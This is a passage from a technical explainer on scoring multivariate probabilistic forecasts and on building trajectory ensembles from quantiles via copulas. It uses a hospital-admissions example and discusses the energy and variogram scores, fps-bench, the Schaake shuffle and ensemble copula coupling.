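Both joint scores favour the forecast in which the days move together, because both days were similarly busy, though one outcome is weak evidence.

Published variogram scores differ in scale because the original formula sums over every ordered pair, while some evaluators average over pairs. Summing over ordered pairs would double the hospital's scores.

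### How strongly each score responds to wrong dependence

Suppose the true correlation between the hospital's days is 0.5 and the forecaster has both marginals exactly right. The expected scores are:

| Forecast dependence | Mean daily CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5 (true) | 5.64 | 8.71 | 1.22 |
| Independent | 5.64 | 8.79 | 1.46 |
| Together | 5.64 | 9.01 | 7.98 |
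| Oppositely | 5.64 | 9.68 | 2.38 |

Wrongly assuming independence raises the energy score by 0.9% and the variogram score by 20%. The energy score is worst (highest) for the forecast in which the days move in opposite directions, while the variogram score is worst for the forecast in which they move together, because that forecast allows no difference between the days.

The energy score has a poor reputation because its changes are small. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated pairs of normally distributed quantities and concluded that the score detects errors in the mean but responds weakly to errors in the variance and especially in the correlation. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, note that the score changed by only 7% in that study's worst case, where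 the forecast assumed zero correlation between perfectly correlated quantities.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the simulation and got the same small percentages, but drew a different conclusion. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast used 0.3, the energy score rose by 5% and the variogram score, with p = 1, by about 25%. They argue that a score's ability to distinguish two forecasts depends on the size of the score difference relative to its variability, not on the percentage change. Most of the energy score comes from uncertainty that every forecaster faces, and this part largely cancels when the evaluator compares two forecasters on the same outcomes.

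They measured this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the mean difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was 0.4 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The variogram score reached that level only when the forecast correlation was 0.6 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. So the energy score was at least as good at detecting the error, despite its smaller percentage changes.

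One of their own proposals, which applies the energy score to the copula alone and multiplies the result by the mean CRPS, supports the argument. In the example above it changed by 12%, more than twice as much as the energy score, but its test statistics were smaller.

This reply doesn't show that the energy score is sensitive in small samples. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a value of 4 with 512 forecasts would shrink to about 1.8 with 100, which is no longer significant. Ziel and Berk also used 16,384 members for every forecast, and smaller ensembles add noise.

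Alexander and colleagues tested the scores on more realistic problems. They fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight series in each dataset, and let each model in turn generate the "true" outcomes. The variogram score with p = 0.5 identified the true model better overall than the energy score or the variogram scores with p = 1 and p = 2. The models differ in their marginals as well as their dependence, so the result does not show how well the scores detect differences in dependence alone.

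*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* re-paired the same samples for each series and time step into more persistent trajectories, so only the dependence changed. This improved the energy score by less than 3% and the variogram score across time by about 20%, which agrees with the hospital's percentages.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest diagnosing wrong dependence from a low CRPS and a high energy score. This is hard to apply because there is no fixed threshold for a high energy score. In the hospital example, the score is 8.79 for the independent forecast and 8.71 for the true one. The evaluator needs a comparison forecast with the same marginals and a different copula. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that predicts several variables jointly. It holds each variable's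 variance fixed, replaces the learned correlations with either zero or a fixed historical matrix, and scores the forecasts again.

### What the variogram score misses

The variogram score depends only on differences between days, so adding the same number to every day's forecast leaves it unchanged. A hospital forecaster who is 20 admissions too high on both days gets the same variogram score as one with no bias, but the bias raises the expected CRPS from 5.64 to 15.4.

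The variogram score also can't separate spread from correlation. Suppose two jointly normal forecasts for a pair of days have the same means. One has a standard deviation of 20 on each day and a correlation of 0.875, and the other has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5. In both, the difference between the days is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so they get the same variogram score for every outcome. The score is proper but therefore not strictly proper, and it needs a marginal score such as the CRPS beside it.

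The Dawid–Sebastiani score also extends to trajectories, with a vector of means and a covariance matrix in place of the mean and variance. When Ziel and Berk repeated the simulation of normal pairs, this score gave the strongest evidence against wrong correlations. But it needs an invertible covariance matrix, and ten members are too few to give one for a 14-day trajectory. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, warn that sampling errors can affect the score unless the ensemble is much larger than the number of quantities being forecast.

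Each joint score has weaknesses, so *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) reports the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also recommend using several scores.

### Scoring a total, a maximum or a date

An evaluator can avoid vector distances by reducing each trajectory to one number, such as its total, and scoring that number with the CRPS. If the joint forecast is right, its forecast of the total is also right, so the expected CRPS of the total is as low as it can be. The same holds for any other single-number summary of the trajectory. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) builds a general framework on this principle and on the fact that a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper.

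The evaluator must compute the number for each member first and then score the resulting set. For the hospital, the observed total is 218, the observed maximum is 110, and admissions first exceed 105 on day 1:

| CRPS of | Together | Independent | Oppositely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-day total | 10.7 | 11.4 | 18.0 |
| The two-day maximum | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| The first day above 105 (in days) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

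To score the date when admissions first exceed 105, the evaluator has to decide what to record if they never do. Recording day 3, one step past the end of the forecast, keeps members that never cross in the score. The independent forecast gives a 31% chance of a crossing by day 1 and 52% by day 2. The crossing came on day 1, so the score is (1 − 0.31)² + (1 − 0.52)² = 0.71.

Scoring the total favours forecasts in which the two days move together, while scoring the maximum or the date favours forecasts in which they move oppositely. When they move oppositely, one of the two days is always at or above 100, so the expected maximum is 108. Over many outcomes, the true forecast would have the best average on each score, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts can depend on the score used. A hospital that plans weekly staffing budgets should therefore look at the total, and one that worries about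 running out of beds should look at the maximum.

Each of these scores evaluates only the distribution of one number, so two forecasts with the same distribution of totals but different timing get the same score for the total.

A user interested in high values can also score the whole trajectory but ignore differences below a threshold. The threshold-weighted energy score does this by raising daily totals below the threshold to the threshold, as the threshold-weighted CRPS does.

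### Scale and weights

The energy score adds squared errors across the quantities in the vector, so quantities on a large scale dominate. For example, an error of ten admissions and two intensive-care patients gives a distance of 10.2, barely more than the admissions error alone. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore advise standardising each quantity first, using the mean and standard deviation of the observations in the test set. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* standardises using only data from before the forecast. The scale mustn't come from the forecast, because a forecaster could then lower the score by overstating the uncertainty.

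The same problem can arise for one quantity forecast over several dates. Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, so the last days of a two-week forecast contribute most of the distance. Dividing each date's error by a typical error for that horizon gives the early days more influence, which suits a user who acts mainly on those days.

Weather forecasters face a similar choice when scoring forecasts across space. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) computes energy scores for one variable at a time, so no score combines different units. It also weights the grid points so that the weighted sum approximates an area average.

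The variogram score's weights apply to pairs of dates. A week has 21 pairs, and only six are neighbouring days, so equal weights give neighbours 29% of the total weight. Scheuerer and Hamill recommend weights proportional to the inverse of the distance between dates unless the evaluator knows something about the correlations. For a week, that raises the neighbours' share to 54%. More weight on distant pairs would suit a hospital that cares whether a surge lasts.

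A power p of 2 gives large differences much more influence, so a few extreme days can dominate the score. The score is most sensitive to small differences when p is 0.5, the value that Scheuerer and Hamill found distinguished best between forecasts.

### Rank histograms for trajectories

A rank histogram for trajectories needs a rule, called a pre-rank function, that turns each path into a number. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a general two-step method. The evaluator first pools the outcome with the members and applies the same pre-rank function to every path in the pool, then ranks the outcome's number among the members' numbers. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, every rank is equally likely, by the same argument as for a single day.

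Average ranking is the easiest rule to follow. The evaluator ranks the paths on each day separately and averages each path's ranks. With the three members above and the outcome of 108 then 110:

| Path | Rank on day 1 | Rank on day 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105, 106 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 113, 98 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 100, 125 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Outcome: 108, 110 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The outcome has the highest average, so it gets rank 4 of 4, although it wasn't the highest on either day. If this happens often, the members are too jagged. Their ups and downs cancel over time, while the real series stays high or low.

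A forecast with too little correlation therefore gives a U-shaped histogram. In the hospital example, a forecast that treats the two days as independent gives their average a standard deviation of 7.1. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is actually 8.7, so the observed average falls in the tails of the forecast too often. A forecast with too much correlation gives a dome-shaped histogram.

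Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen demonstrate both shapes with simulated ten-day trajectories and 50-member ensembles, in which the forecast for each individual day is perfectly calibrated. The true correlation between neighbouring days is 0.72, while the two faulty forecasts have correlations of 0.51 and 0.82. They call the first "too strong" and the second "too weak", but their covariance formula implies the reverse.

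They compare this rule with three others:

- **Multivariate ranking** counts how many paths in the pool are at or below a given path on every day. Over ten days, few paths are entirely below another, so the rule detects little.
- **Band depth ranking** measures how central a path is, by counting how often it lies between pairs of other paths. It can't distinguish a biased ensemble from one with too little spread.
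- **Minimum spanning tree ranking** removes one path and measures the shortest network that connects the rest. Removing an outlying path leaves a short network, so this also measures how central a path is and has the same weakness.

With average ranking, a forecast that is too low on some days and too high on others can look calibrated because the errors cancel. Members with too little spread on each day produce the same U shape as members with too little correlation, so the evaluator should check the daily histograms first. The total and the maximum can also serve as pre-ranks, and their histograms are easier to explain to a user.

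### How fps-bench combines six scores

Forecast Path Score Bench (fps-bench), which Yao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, puts most of these ideas into one benchmark for time-series models. It uses 94 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, an existing forecasting benchmark, and leaves out those where missing values prevent some of the scores from being computed. Every model supplies 32 trajectories per forecast, which the benchmark scores in six ways:

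| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Energy score | The whole path |
| Differenced energy score | The first value and each later step-to-step change |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | Differences between all pairs of times, equally weighted |
| CRPS of the total | The sum over the forecast period |
| CRPS of the maximum | The peak |
| CRPS of the first-passage time | When the series first exceeds a recent high |

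The differenced energy score is more sensitive to jagged paths than the ordinary energy score. In the hospital example, it uses the first value and the change to the second (108 and +2) instead of the two values (108 and 110). Assuming independence when the true correlation is 0.5 then raises the expected score by 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary score.

For the first-passage time, the threshold is the highest value in a stretch of recent history no longer than the forecast period. If a path never exceeds the threshold, the benchmark records the time as one step past the end of the forecast period. The other five scores use values divided by the average absolute change from one season to the next in the series' history. The forecast doesn't affect this scale.

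The benchmark uses the ordinary ensemble scores rather than the fair ones, which would require the 32 paths to be independent. The ordinary scores penalise small ensembles, but all models supply the same number of paths, so none gains an advantage from ensemble size.

To combine the scores, the benchmark divides each model's mean loss on a task by the loss of Seasonal Naive, a baseline that repeats the values from one season earlier. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, takes the geometric mean over all tasks and all six scores, and subtracts the result from 1. Zero means the model is as good as the baseline, and higher is better. A model that halves the baseline's loss on three scores and matches it on the other three gets 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29.

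The ratios make scores with different units comparable, but they weaken the guarantee that honest forecasts score best. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score relative to a baseline can be improper even when the underlying score is proper. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the losses, so a near-zero loss on one task can greatly lower the average. A model could therefore gain by making overly narrow forecasts on tasks with few outcomes. With many outcomes per task, the mean loss is close to its expected value and this incentive weakens.

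Each series is scored as a separate path, so the main score doesn't measure dependence between series. Yao and colleagues measure that dependence separately on 35 tasks, using a variogram score across series at the same time step. All six scores improve when the marginal forecasts improve, so a high total doesn't show that a model has learned the dependence. To isolate the effect of dependence, they recombined one model's values into different paths and rescored them.

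## Building an ensemble from quantiles

A forecaster who has only daily quantiles can still build an ensemble, but has to supply what the quantiles leave out. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Interpolate between each day's quantiles.
2. Choose the shape of the tails beyond the outermost quantiles.
3. Draw one value per member for each day.
4. Decide which values on different days belong to the same member.

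The quantiles give good guidance for the interpolation, little for the tails and none for the pairing, which amounts to choosing a copula.

### Interpolation and tails

The forecaster first sorts any quantiles that cross, then usually joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines. The hospital's 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are 108.4 and 112.8, so the estimated 0.85 quantile is 110.6, compared with a true value of 110.4.

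For the tails, the simplest rule is to treat the outermost quantiles as hard limits, so that no member falls below 87.2 or rises above 112.8. The main alternative is an exponential tail. Between the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles, the chance of a higher value halves from 20% to 10%, while admissions rise by 4.4. An exponential tail assumes that every further halving adds another 4.4. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* uses the formula

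Q(u) = Q(0.9) + (Q(0.9) − Q(0.8)) × log₂(0.1/(1 − u))

for levels u above 0.9, and its mirror image for levels below 0.1. For one day at the hospital, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Hard limits | Exponential tails | True normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8.3 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 120 admissions | 0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 quantile | 112.8 | 127.4 | 123.3 |

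Hard limits make every day look too predictable, and exponential tails make extreme days a little too common. If the true distribution has heavier tails, the exponential rule can be very accurate. For the Student t distribution that matches the hospital's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, the rule gives a 0.99 quantile of 128.9, compared with the true value of 129.2.

Counts also need a lower limit of zero. Suppose a small ward's 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles are 1 and 2 admissions. The exponential rule then gives 0 at level 0.05, so one ensemble member in twenty would be negative. Baron and colleagues avoid this by making the lower tail decay towards zero.

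The best tail can depend on how the forecaster pairs the days. Yao and colleagues built trajectories from the quantiles of TimesFM-3 and scored them on fps-bench. Exponential tails improved the score from 0.534 to 0.545 when the days were paired with a correlation that fades over time, but worsened it from 0.492 to 0.475 when they were paired independently. Yao and colleagues conclude that exponential tails are generally better, but hard limits did better under four of the eight pairing rules they tried with this model. Hard limits probably help with independent pairing because a long path of independent draws almost always includes an extreme day, and the limits keep the path's peak from being much too high.

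Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that errors in the tails also affect estimates that depend on whole paths, such as when admissions first exceed a threshold. They advise retraining the model to predict the 0.01 or 0.99 quantile if a user needs it, instead of extrapolating from deciles.

### Drawing values for each day

A forecaster can draw an ensemble member at random by picking a level uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the quantile at that level. Alternatively, the forecaster can take M quantiles at evenly spaced levels, such as i/(M + 1) or (i − 0.5)/M for i = 1, …, M. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) recommends i/(M + 1) for its calibration, although (i − 0.5)/M has the lower expected CRPS.

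Even spacing removes the sampling noise from each day's distribution, which helps small ensembles most. In Yao and colleagues' tests with TimesFM-3, it raised the fps-bench score from 0.537 to 0.545 with 32 paths, but only from 0.548 to 0.549 with 512. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) compared random and evenly spaced values under the same Gaussian copula, for temperature and wind speed at 24 German weather stations. Even spacing improved the energy and variogram scores by 1% to 1.5%.

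### Independent pairing and shared ranks

Suppose the ensemble has three members, and their values on each of two days are 90, 100 and 110. The first day's values can be paired with the second day's in six ways, all of which leave each day's forecast unchanged.

One rule is to pair the values for different days at random, which treats the days as independent. The correlation is then zero on average, but a small ensemble can have a strong correlation by chance. The rank correlation of M randomly paired members has a standard deviation of 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.33 for ten members and 0.14 for fifty. Using even spacing doesn't remove this noise, because the spacing affects only the values for each day.

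Another rule gives each member the same rank on every day, so the members are the quantile curves (90, 90), (100, 100) and (110, 110).

Neither rule needs any data. The other rules take the dependence from past observations or from a model.

### The Schaake shuffle

The Schaake shuffle, which Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004 for rainfall and temperature forecasts, takes the ranks from past observations. The hospital needs as many past periods as the ensemble has members. Suppose it recorded 97 then 112, 88 then 91, and 105 then 103 in three past two-day periods.

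The hospital first ranks the three values on each day. On the first day, the values 97, 88 and 105 have ranks 2, 1 and 3. On the second day, the ranks are 3, 1 and 2. The past rank pairs are therefore (2, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 2).

It then replaces each rank with the forecast value of the same rank for that day. The pair (2, 3) takes the middle value for the first day and the highest for the second, giving the member (100, 110). The pair (1, 1) gives (90, 90), and (3, 2) gives (110, 100). The members have the same rank correlation as the past periods, which is 0.5 here. The method uses only the ranks of the past values, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital was busier or quieter then.

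The shuffle copies whole past patterns, so it can reproduce any dependence in the history without a formula for it, but it needs enough suitable history. The version in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* steps back through the record one forecast period at a time, which keeps Mondays lined up with Mondays in a seven-day hospital forecast. If the record is too short for this, it moves back one time step at a time, which loses that alignment, and if that is still not enough, it reuses periods.

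Schefzik and colleagues see a bigger limitation in the standard shuffle, which ignores current conditions. A hospital gets the same kind of ranks during an outbreak as in a quiet summer. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) develops a version that chooses past dates with similar forecast situations, based on features such as the mean and spread of the raw weather ensemble. Another version chooses dates whose observations agree best with the current marginal forecasts.

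### Ensemble copula coupling

Ensemble copula coupling instead takes the ranks from a raw ensemble. Weather centres often have one, which they correct separately for each place and time. The corrections improve the marginals but lose the pairing of values across places and times.

Suppose a simulation of the hospital's admissions over two days has three runs: 86 then 99, 95 then 104, and 92 then 97. Past errors show that its forecasts are too low and have too little spread, so the corrected values for each day are 90, 100 and 110. Ranked from lowest to highest within each day, the runs have the rank pairs (1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 1). Each run keeps its ranks but takes the corrected values, so the new members are (90, 100), (110, 110) and (100, 90).

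The ranks come from today's forecast, so the dependence can change with the situation. The method takes little computation because it only requires sorting. It assumes that the members are exchangeable and that the simulation represents the dependence realistically. Schefzik and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for weather models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, but still advise checking it against observations. Perez-Diaz and colleagues add that any errors in the raw ensemble's dependence carry over to the new ensemble.

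A variant uses more of the raw ensemble than the ranks of its members. It fits a smooth distribution to the raw members, finds each member's quantile level in that distribution, and takes the corrected forecast's quantile at the same level. A raw member far above the others therefore stays far above them. Schefzik and colleagues compared this variant with random draws and evenly spaced quantiles on ECMWF forecasts for three German cities, and recommend evenly spaced quantiles.

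An epidemic forecasting hub that collects only quantiles has no raw ensemble to copy, so it has to use past observations or a formula.

### A Gaussian copula with fading correlation

The most common formula is a Gaussian copula with an AR(1) structure, in which the correlation between two days is ρ raised to the number of days between them. The earlier example of a week's total used this pattern with ρ = 0.5.

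To build one member, the hospital's forecaster draws independent standard normal numbers, one per day, say 1.2 and −0.3. The first number stays as it is. The second becomes

0.5 × 1.2 + √(1 − 0.5²) × (−0.3) = 0.34,

which gives it the right correlation with the first. The standard normal distribution function turns 1.2 and 0.34 into the levels 0.885 and 0.633. Reading those levels off the interpolated quantiles gives about 112 admissions on the first day and 103 on the second. The third day's number starts from 0.34 in the same way.

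The Gaussian copula determines only how the levels are linked across days, so each day's admissions can have any distribution. A forecaster who prefers evenly spaced values can reorder them to match the ranks of the normal draws, as in the Schaake shuffle.

The Gaussian copula is simple to fit, but it can make runs of extreme days too rare. With a correlation of 0.5 between two days, if the first exceeds its 0.99 quantile, the second exceeds its own 13% of the time. That chance falls towards zero as the quantile level approaches 1. Under a Student t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it falls only to about 25%.

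### Correlated outcomes and correlated errors

Baron and colleagues set ρ to the correlation between successive past values of the series. The Schaake shuffle also uses past observations. Both methods therefore measure the dependence between outcomes, not between forecast errors.

The difference can be large. In the earlier case, daily totals have a standard deviation of 20 over the year but only 10 around each day's expected total. If the expected total changes so slowly with the season that successive days share it, and their errors are independent, the raw totals on successive days have a correlation of 300/400 = 0.75. All of this correlation comes from the season, which the daily quantiles already include.

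A forecaster who uses 0.75 puts the 0.9 quantile of a two-day total at 224.0. The right value is 218.1, and the total exceeds 224.0 only 4.5% of the time instead of 10%. One remedy is to find the quantile level at which each past outcome fell in its own forecast, then measure the dependence between those levels. This requires an archive of past forecasts or a model the forecaster can rerun on old data.

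Working with errors doesn't always improve the result, however. In Yao and colleagues' tests with TimesFM-3, a version they label "residual AR(1)" scored 0.530 on fps-bench, compared with 0.545 when the correlation came from the raw history.

### How the rules compare on weather forecasts

Lakatos compared these rules on ECMWF's 50-member forecasts for two days ahead, using 129 German stations for wind speed and 69 for temperature. Correcting each station separately improved the mean CRPS by 13% for wind and 12% for temperature. But treating the corrected stations as independent made the variogram score worse than that of the uncorrected ensemble, because it removed the dependence between stations.

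Any of the standard rules repaired most of this damage. Independence was 9% worse on the energy score, and 27% to 29% worse on the variogram score, than the Schaake shuffle that matches past dates to the current marginals. The standard rules differed much less from each other, and none was consistently best. In a separate test with 24 stations, ensemble copula coupling had the best energy score across stations among the standard rules, while a version of the Schaake shuffle had the best energy score across temperature and wind. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) also notes that earlier comparisons often found that the two methods performed similarly.

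Lakatos then searched for better ranks directly, starting from the ranks of 50 past observations. Each step swaps two ranks at one station and keeps the swap if it improves a combination of the energy and variogram scores on training data. After 50,000 steps, the method applies the resulting ranks to new forecasts. In separate wind and temperature studies, it improved on the best standard rule by 1.1% to 2.0% in energy score and 5.5% to 8.0% in variogram score.

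Several of the successful versions used one fixed set of ranks for every day of the test period. This suggests that a good estimate of the average dependence can work better than a noisy estimate of each day's dependence.

### A copula against step-by-step sampling

A model that outputs quantiles for many days at once can also sample trajectories one day at a time, feeding each draw back in as data. The dependence between days then comes from the model, but ten 14-day paths require 140 model runs, whereas a copula needs only one.

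Baron and colleagues compared the copula with step-by-step sampling on three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex. They generated ten paths for each series in several public collections, including data from the M1, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. The copula used a single ρ for each series. Its variogram scores and CRPS values were generally similar to or better than those of step-by-step sampling. On the daily M4 series, the copula was 3.7 times faster with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times faster with TiRex and 100.4 times faster with TimesFM.

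The improvement in CRPS comes from using the model's direct quantiles for each day instead of building later days on earlier draws. The copula can't contribute because it doesn't change the marginals. Baron and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding the errors that accumulate when the model uses its own output as input. For a series with a steady upward trend, for example, some of the step-by-step paths departed from the trend or began to grow exponentially.

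The experiment therefore supports using the copula, which takes less computation, in place of step-by-step sampling from this kind of model. It doesn't show how a copula would compare with a model trained to generate whole trajectories.

Baron and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict ρ from a series' recent values. The best network improved the variogram score on three of four test collections, so estimates of the dependence can be improved somewhat.

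### The same values in different pairings

The re-pairing experiment in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, mentioned earlier, covered 14 forecasting tasks with several related series each, using quantiles from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. For each series and date, the authors drew one set of evenly spaced values and gave the same set to every pairing rule. The table shows the improvement over independent pairing with 100 paths:

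| Pairing rule | Energy score | Variogram score across time | Variogram score across series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading correlation over time | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Correlation between series only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Both | 2.5% | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| Schaake-style ranks from history | 1.8% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The zeros are expected because a rule that links only dates leaves the series independent of each other, and a rule that links only series leaves the dates independent. Fading correlation also improved the CRPS of the highest value in the forecast by 25% and the CRPS of the overall average by 10%.

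Much of the gain came from assuming that neighbouring dates are strongly related. Setting ρ to 0.9 for every series improved the variogram score across time by 20.3%, compared with 21.5% when estimating ρ from each history, a difference that could be due to chance. The value of ρ still mattered, since 0.5 improved the score by only 7.3% and 0.99 by 14.6%.

The results with ten paths are less reliable because the experiment used the fair formula for the energy score, which isn't valid for evenly spaced values. With ten paths, independent pairing scored 8.91 on evenly spaced values and 9.28 on random draws. With 100 paths, the scores were 9.25 and 9.29, so the problem had nearly disappeared. Repeating the experiment with 100 random draws also gave almost the same improvements from fading correlation, 21.9% across time and 2.6% on the energy score.

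The gain across time appeared in all 14 tasks, and the gain across series appeared in 11. For weekly new COVID-19 cases in the UK, adding the historical correlations made the score across series 9% worse. On an air-quality task, adding both kinds of correlation nearly doubled the CRPS of the overall average, although that task had only three forecasts per model.

### PathFM against quantiles with added dependence

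The authors of *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* compared simple pairing rules with independence, which is a weak competitor. Yao and colleagues compared them with PathFM. They turned the quantiles of other models into 32 trajectories using eight pairing rules and both kinds of tail. With the better tail for each rule, TimesFM-3 had these scores on fps-bench, where higher is better:

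| How TimesFM-3's values were paired | Score |
|---|---|
| One shared rank | 0.474 |
| Independently | 0.492 |
| Ranks from blocks of history | 0.526 |
| D-vine, a copula built from pairs of dates | 0.536 |
| Fading correlation from history | 0.545 |

The larger PathFM model scored 0.5458, and TimesFM-3 with fading correlation scored 0.5446. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.013, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better, and neither do tests with up to 2,000 paths. The comparison slightly favours TimesFM-3, because Yao and colleagues chose its best combination of tail and pairing rule after seeing the results.

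TimesFM-3 also has better marginals. On fev-bench, which scores each date separately, it scored 0.490 and PathFM scored 0.474. PathFM could therefore be better at modeling dependence between dates, even though the two models tied on fps-bench.

Yao and colleagues tested this by re-pairing the values in 128 of PathFM's own trajectories. PathFM's original pairing scored 0.552, a fading correlation taken from history scored 0.532, and independent pairing scored 0.467. The fading correlation therefore recovered about three-quarters of the original pairing's gain over independence. The 0.020 gap between the original pairing and the fading correlation has a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.027. The original pairing also did better on all six of the benchmark's scores, so PathFM has learned something about dependence that a single correlation per series doesn't capture.

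PathFM's advantage is largest when little history is available for estimating a correlation. When both models used only the last 64 values of each series, PathFM led TimesFM-3 with fading correlation by 0.032, a significant difference. With up to 8,192 values, the lead shrank to 0.007 and was not significant. A hospital with two months of daily records has about 60 values, so it is closer to the first case.

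PathFM was again better than independent pairing at dependence between series, but Yao and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from TimesFM-3 combined with correlations estimated from history.

A quantile model with a copula is no longer always faster than a model that generates trajectories directly. On the same graphics card, the smaller PathFM model generated 32 trajectories in 52 milliseconds, and the larger one takes about twice as long. TimesFM-3 took 161 milliseconds to produce its quantiles and pair them independently, while Chronos-2 took 23.

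### When the dependence changes

Every rule that takes its ranks or correlations from history assumes that future dependence will be similar. Suppose the hospital's forecast errors on successive days have had a correlation of 0.2 for the past year, and an outbreak raises it to 0.8. A copula fitted to the past year gives a 1.7% chance that both days exceed 112.8, but the true chance is now 5.6%. Checks on single days would not detect the change if the daily quantiles were still perfectly calibrated, which they could be.

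The error is greatest during an outbreak, which is when the hospital most needs to know the chance of a long run of busy days. Ensemble copula coupling can adapt if the raw ensemble represents the outbreak. Choosing similar past dates can also help, but only if the record includes an earlier outbreak.

Updating the dependence from recent data is another option, but it adds noise. Lakatos tested daily updates based on the last 30 or 60 days. The updates usually helped a little when wind and temperature had separate sets of ranks. In the joint study of 24 stations, they reduced one version's improvement in the variogram score across stations from 2.1% to 0.3%, and turned another's 0.8% improvement into a 2.2% loss.

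### Evidence on decisions

None of these experiments tested whether better pairing leads to better decisions. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* acknowledges this, and adds that better scores don't prove that a method has found the true dependence. The closest evidence is the improvement in forecasts of totals, peaks and crossing times, which planners often use.

A better forecast of a total can still leave a decision unchanged. In the earlier example of a week with fading correlation, assuming independence gave a 0.9 quantile of 734 admissions instead of the correct 753. If the hospital can add weekly capacity only in steps of 100 patients, it would plan for 800 either way. If it can add capacity in steps of 10, assuming independence would lead it to plan for 740 instead of 760 and run short about twice as often as it intended. To measure how much the pairing helps,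 the hospital would have to replay past weeks, choose its staffing from each ensemble and compare the costs.

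## Comparing forecasts given in different forms

A hospital may have to choose between one forecaster who supplies deciles of admissions for each day and another who supplies ten simulated trajectories. For a single day, both forecasts describe a distribution of admissions, and each form has its own usual score in units of admissions. Comparing these two scores directly can rank a biased forecaster above a perfect one.

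### One perfect forecaster, four scores

Suppose a forecaster knows that the first day's admissions follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The forecaster issues this belief in four forms:

| What the forecaster issues | Usual score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The normal distribution itself | Exact CRPS | 5.64 |
| Nine deciles | WIS | 6.17 |
| The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles | WIS | 5.03 |
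| Ten random members | Ordinary CRPS | 6.21 |

Every row represents the same belief, so the scores differ only because of the form of the forecast and the scoring formula. The last score is higher than the first because the ordinary CRPS penalizes small ensembles. The two WIS figures differ because they use different quantile levels.

To derive them, start with the expected pinball loss of any forecast q at level τ. If outcomes are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a = (q − μ)/σ, the expected loss is

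σ × [φ(a) + a × (Φ(a) − τ)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its distribution function. At the true quantile, Φ(a) equals τ, so the second term disappears. The expected loss of a perfect forecast is therefore the standard deviation times the standard normal density at that quantile. At level 0.9 this gives the 1.75 found earlier. The WIS averages doubled losses over N levels, so

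expected WIS = (2σ/N) × Σ φ(zₙ),

where zₙ is the standard normal quantile at the n-th level. The nine densities for the deciles add up to 2.778, and 20 × 2.778/9 = 6.17. The 23 densities for the hub's levels add up to 5.789, and 20 × 5.789/23 = 5.03. Averaging over every level from 0 to 1 gives σ/√π = 5.64, the exact CRPS.

The average over the deciles is too high because they leave out the outermost levels, where a perfect forecaster's losses are small. The 19 evenly spaced hub levels from 0.05 to 0.95 would give an average of 5.91 on their own. The other four hub levels, at 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99, have very small losses but count as much as the median, so including them lowers the average to 5.03.

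Now suppose a rival submits the 23 quantiles, each five admissions too high every day. The rival's expected WIS is 5.66, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 6.21 with ten members or 6.17 with deciles. Under the exact CRPS, the rival would score 6.34 and the perfect forecaster 5.64.

### Putting both forms on one scale

An evaluator can reduce every forecast to the same quantile levels, correct each score so that it estimates the exact CRPS, or fit a full distribution to every forecast. The perfect forecaster's expected scores are then:

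| Method | Nine deciles | 23 hub quantiles | Ten random members | Fifty random members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score for each form | 6.17 | 5.03 | 6.21 | 5.75 |
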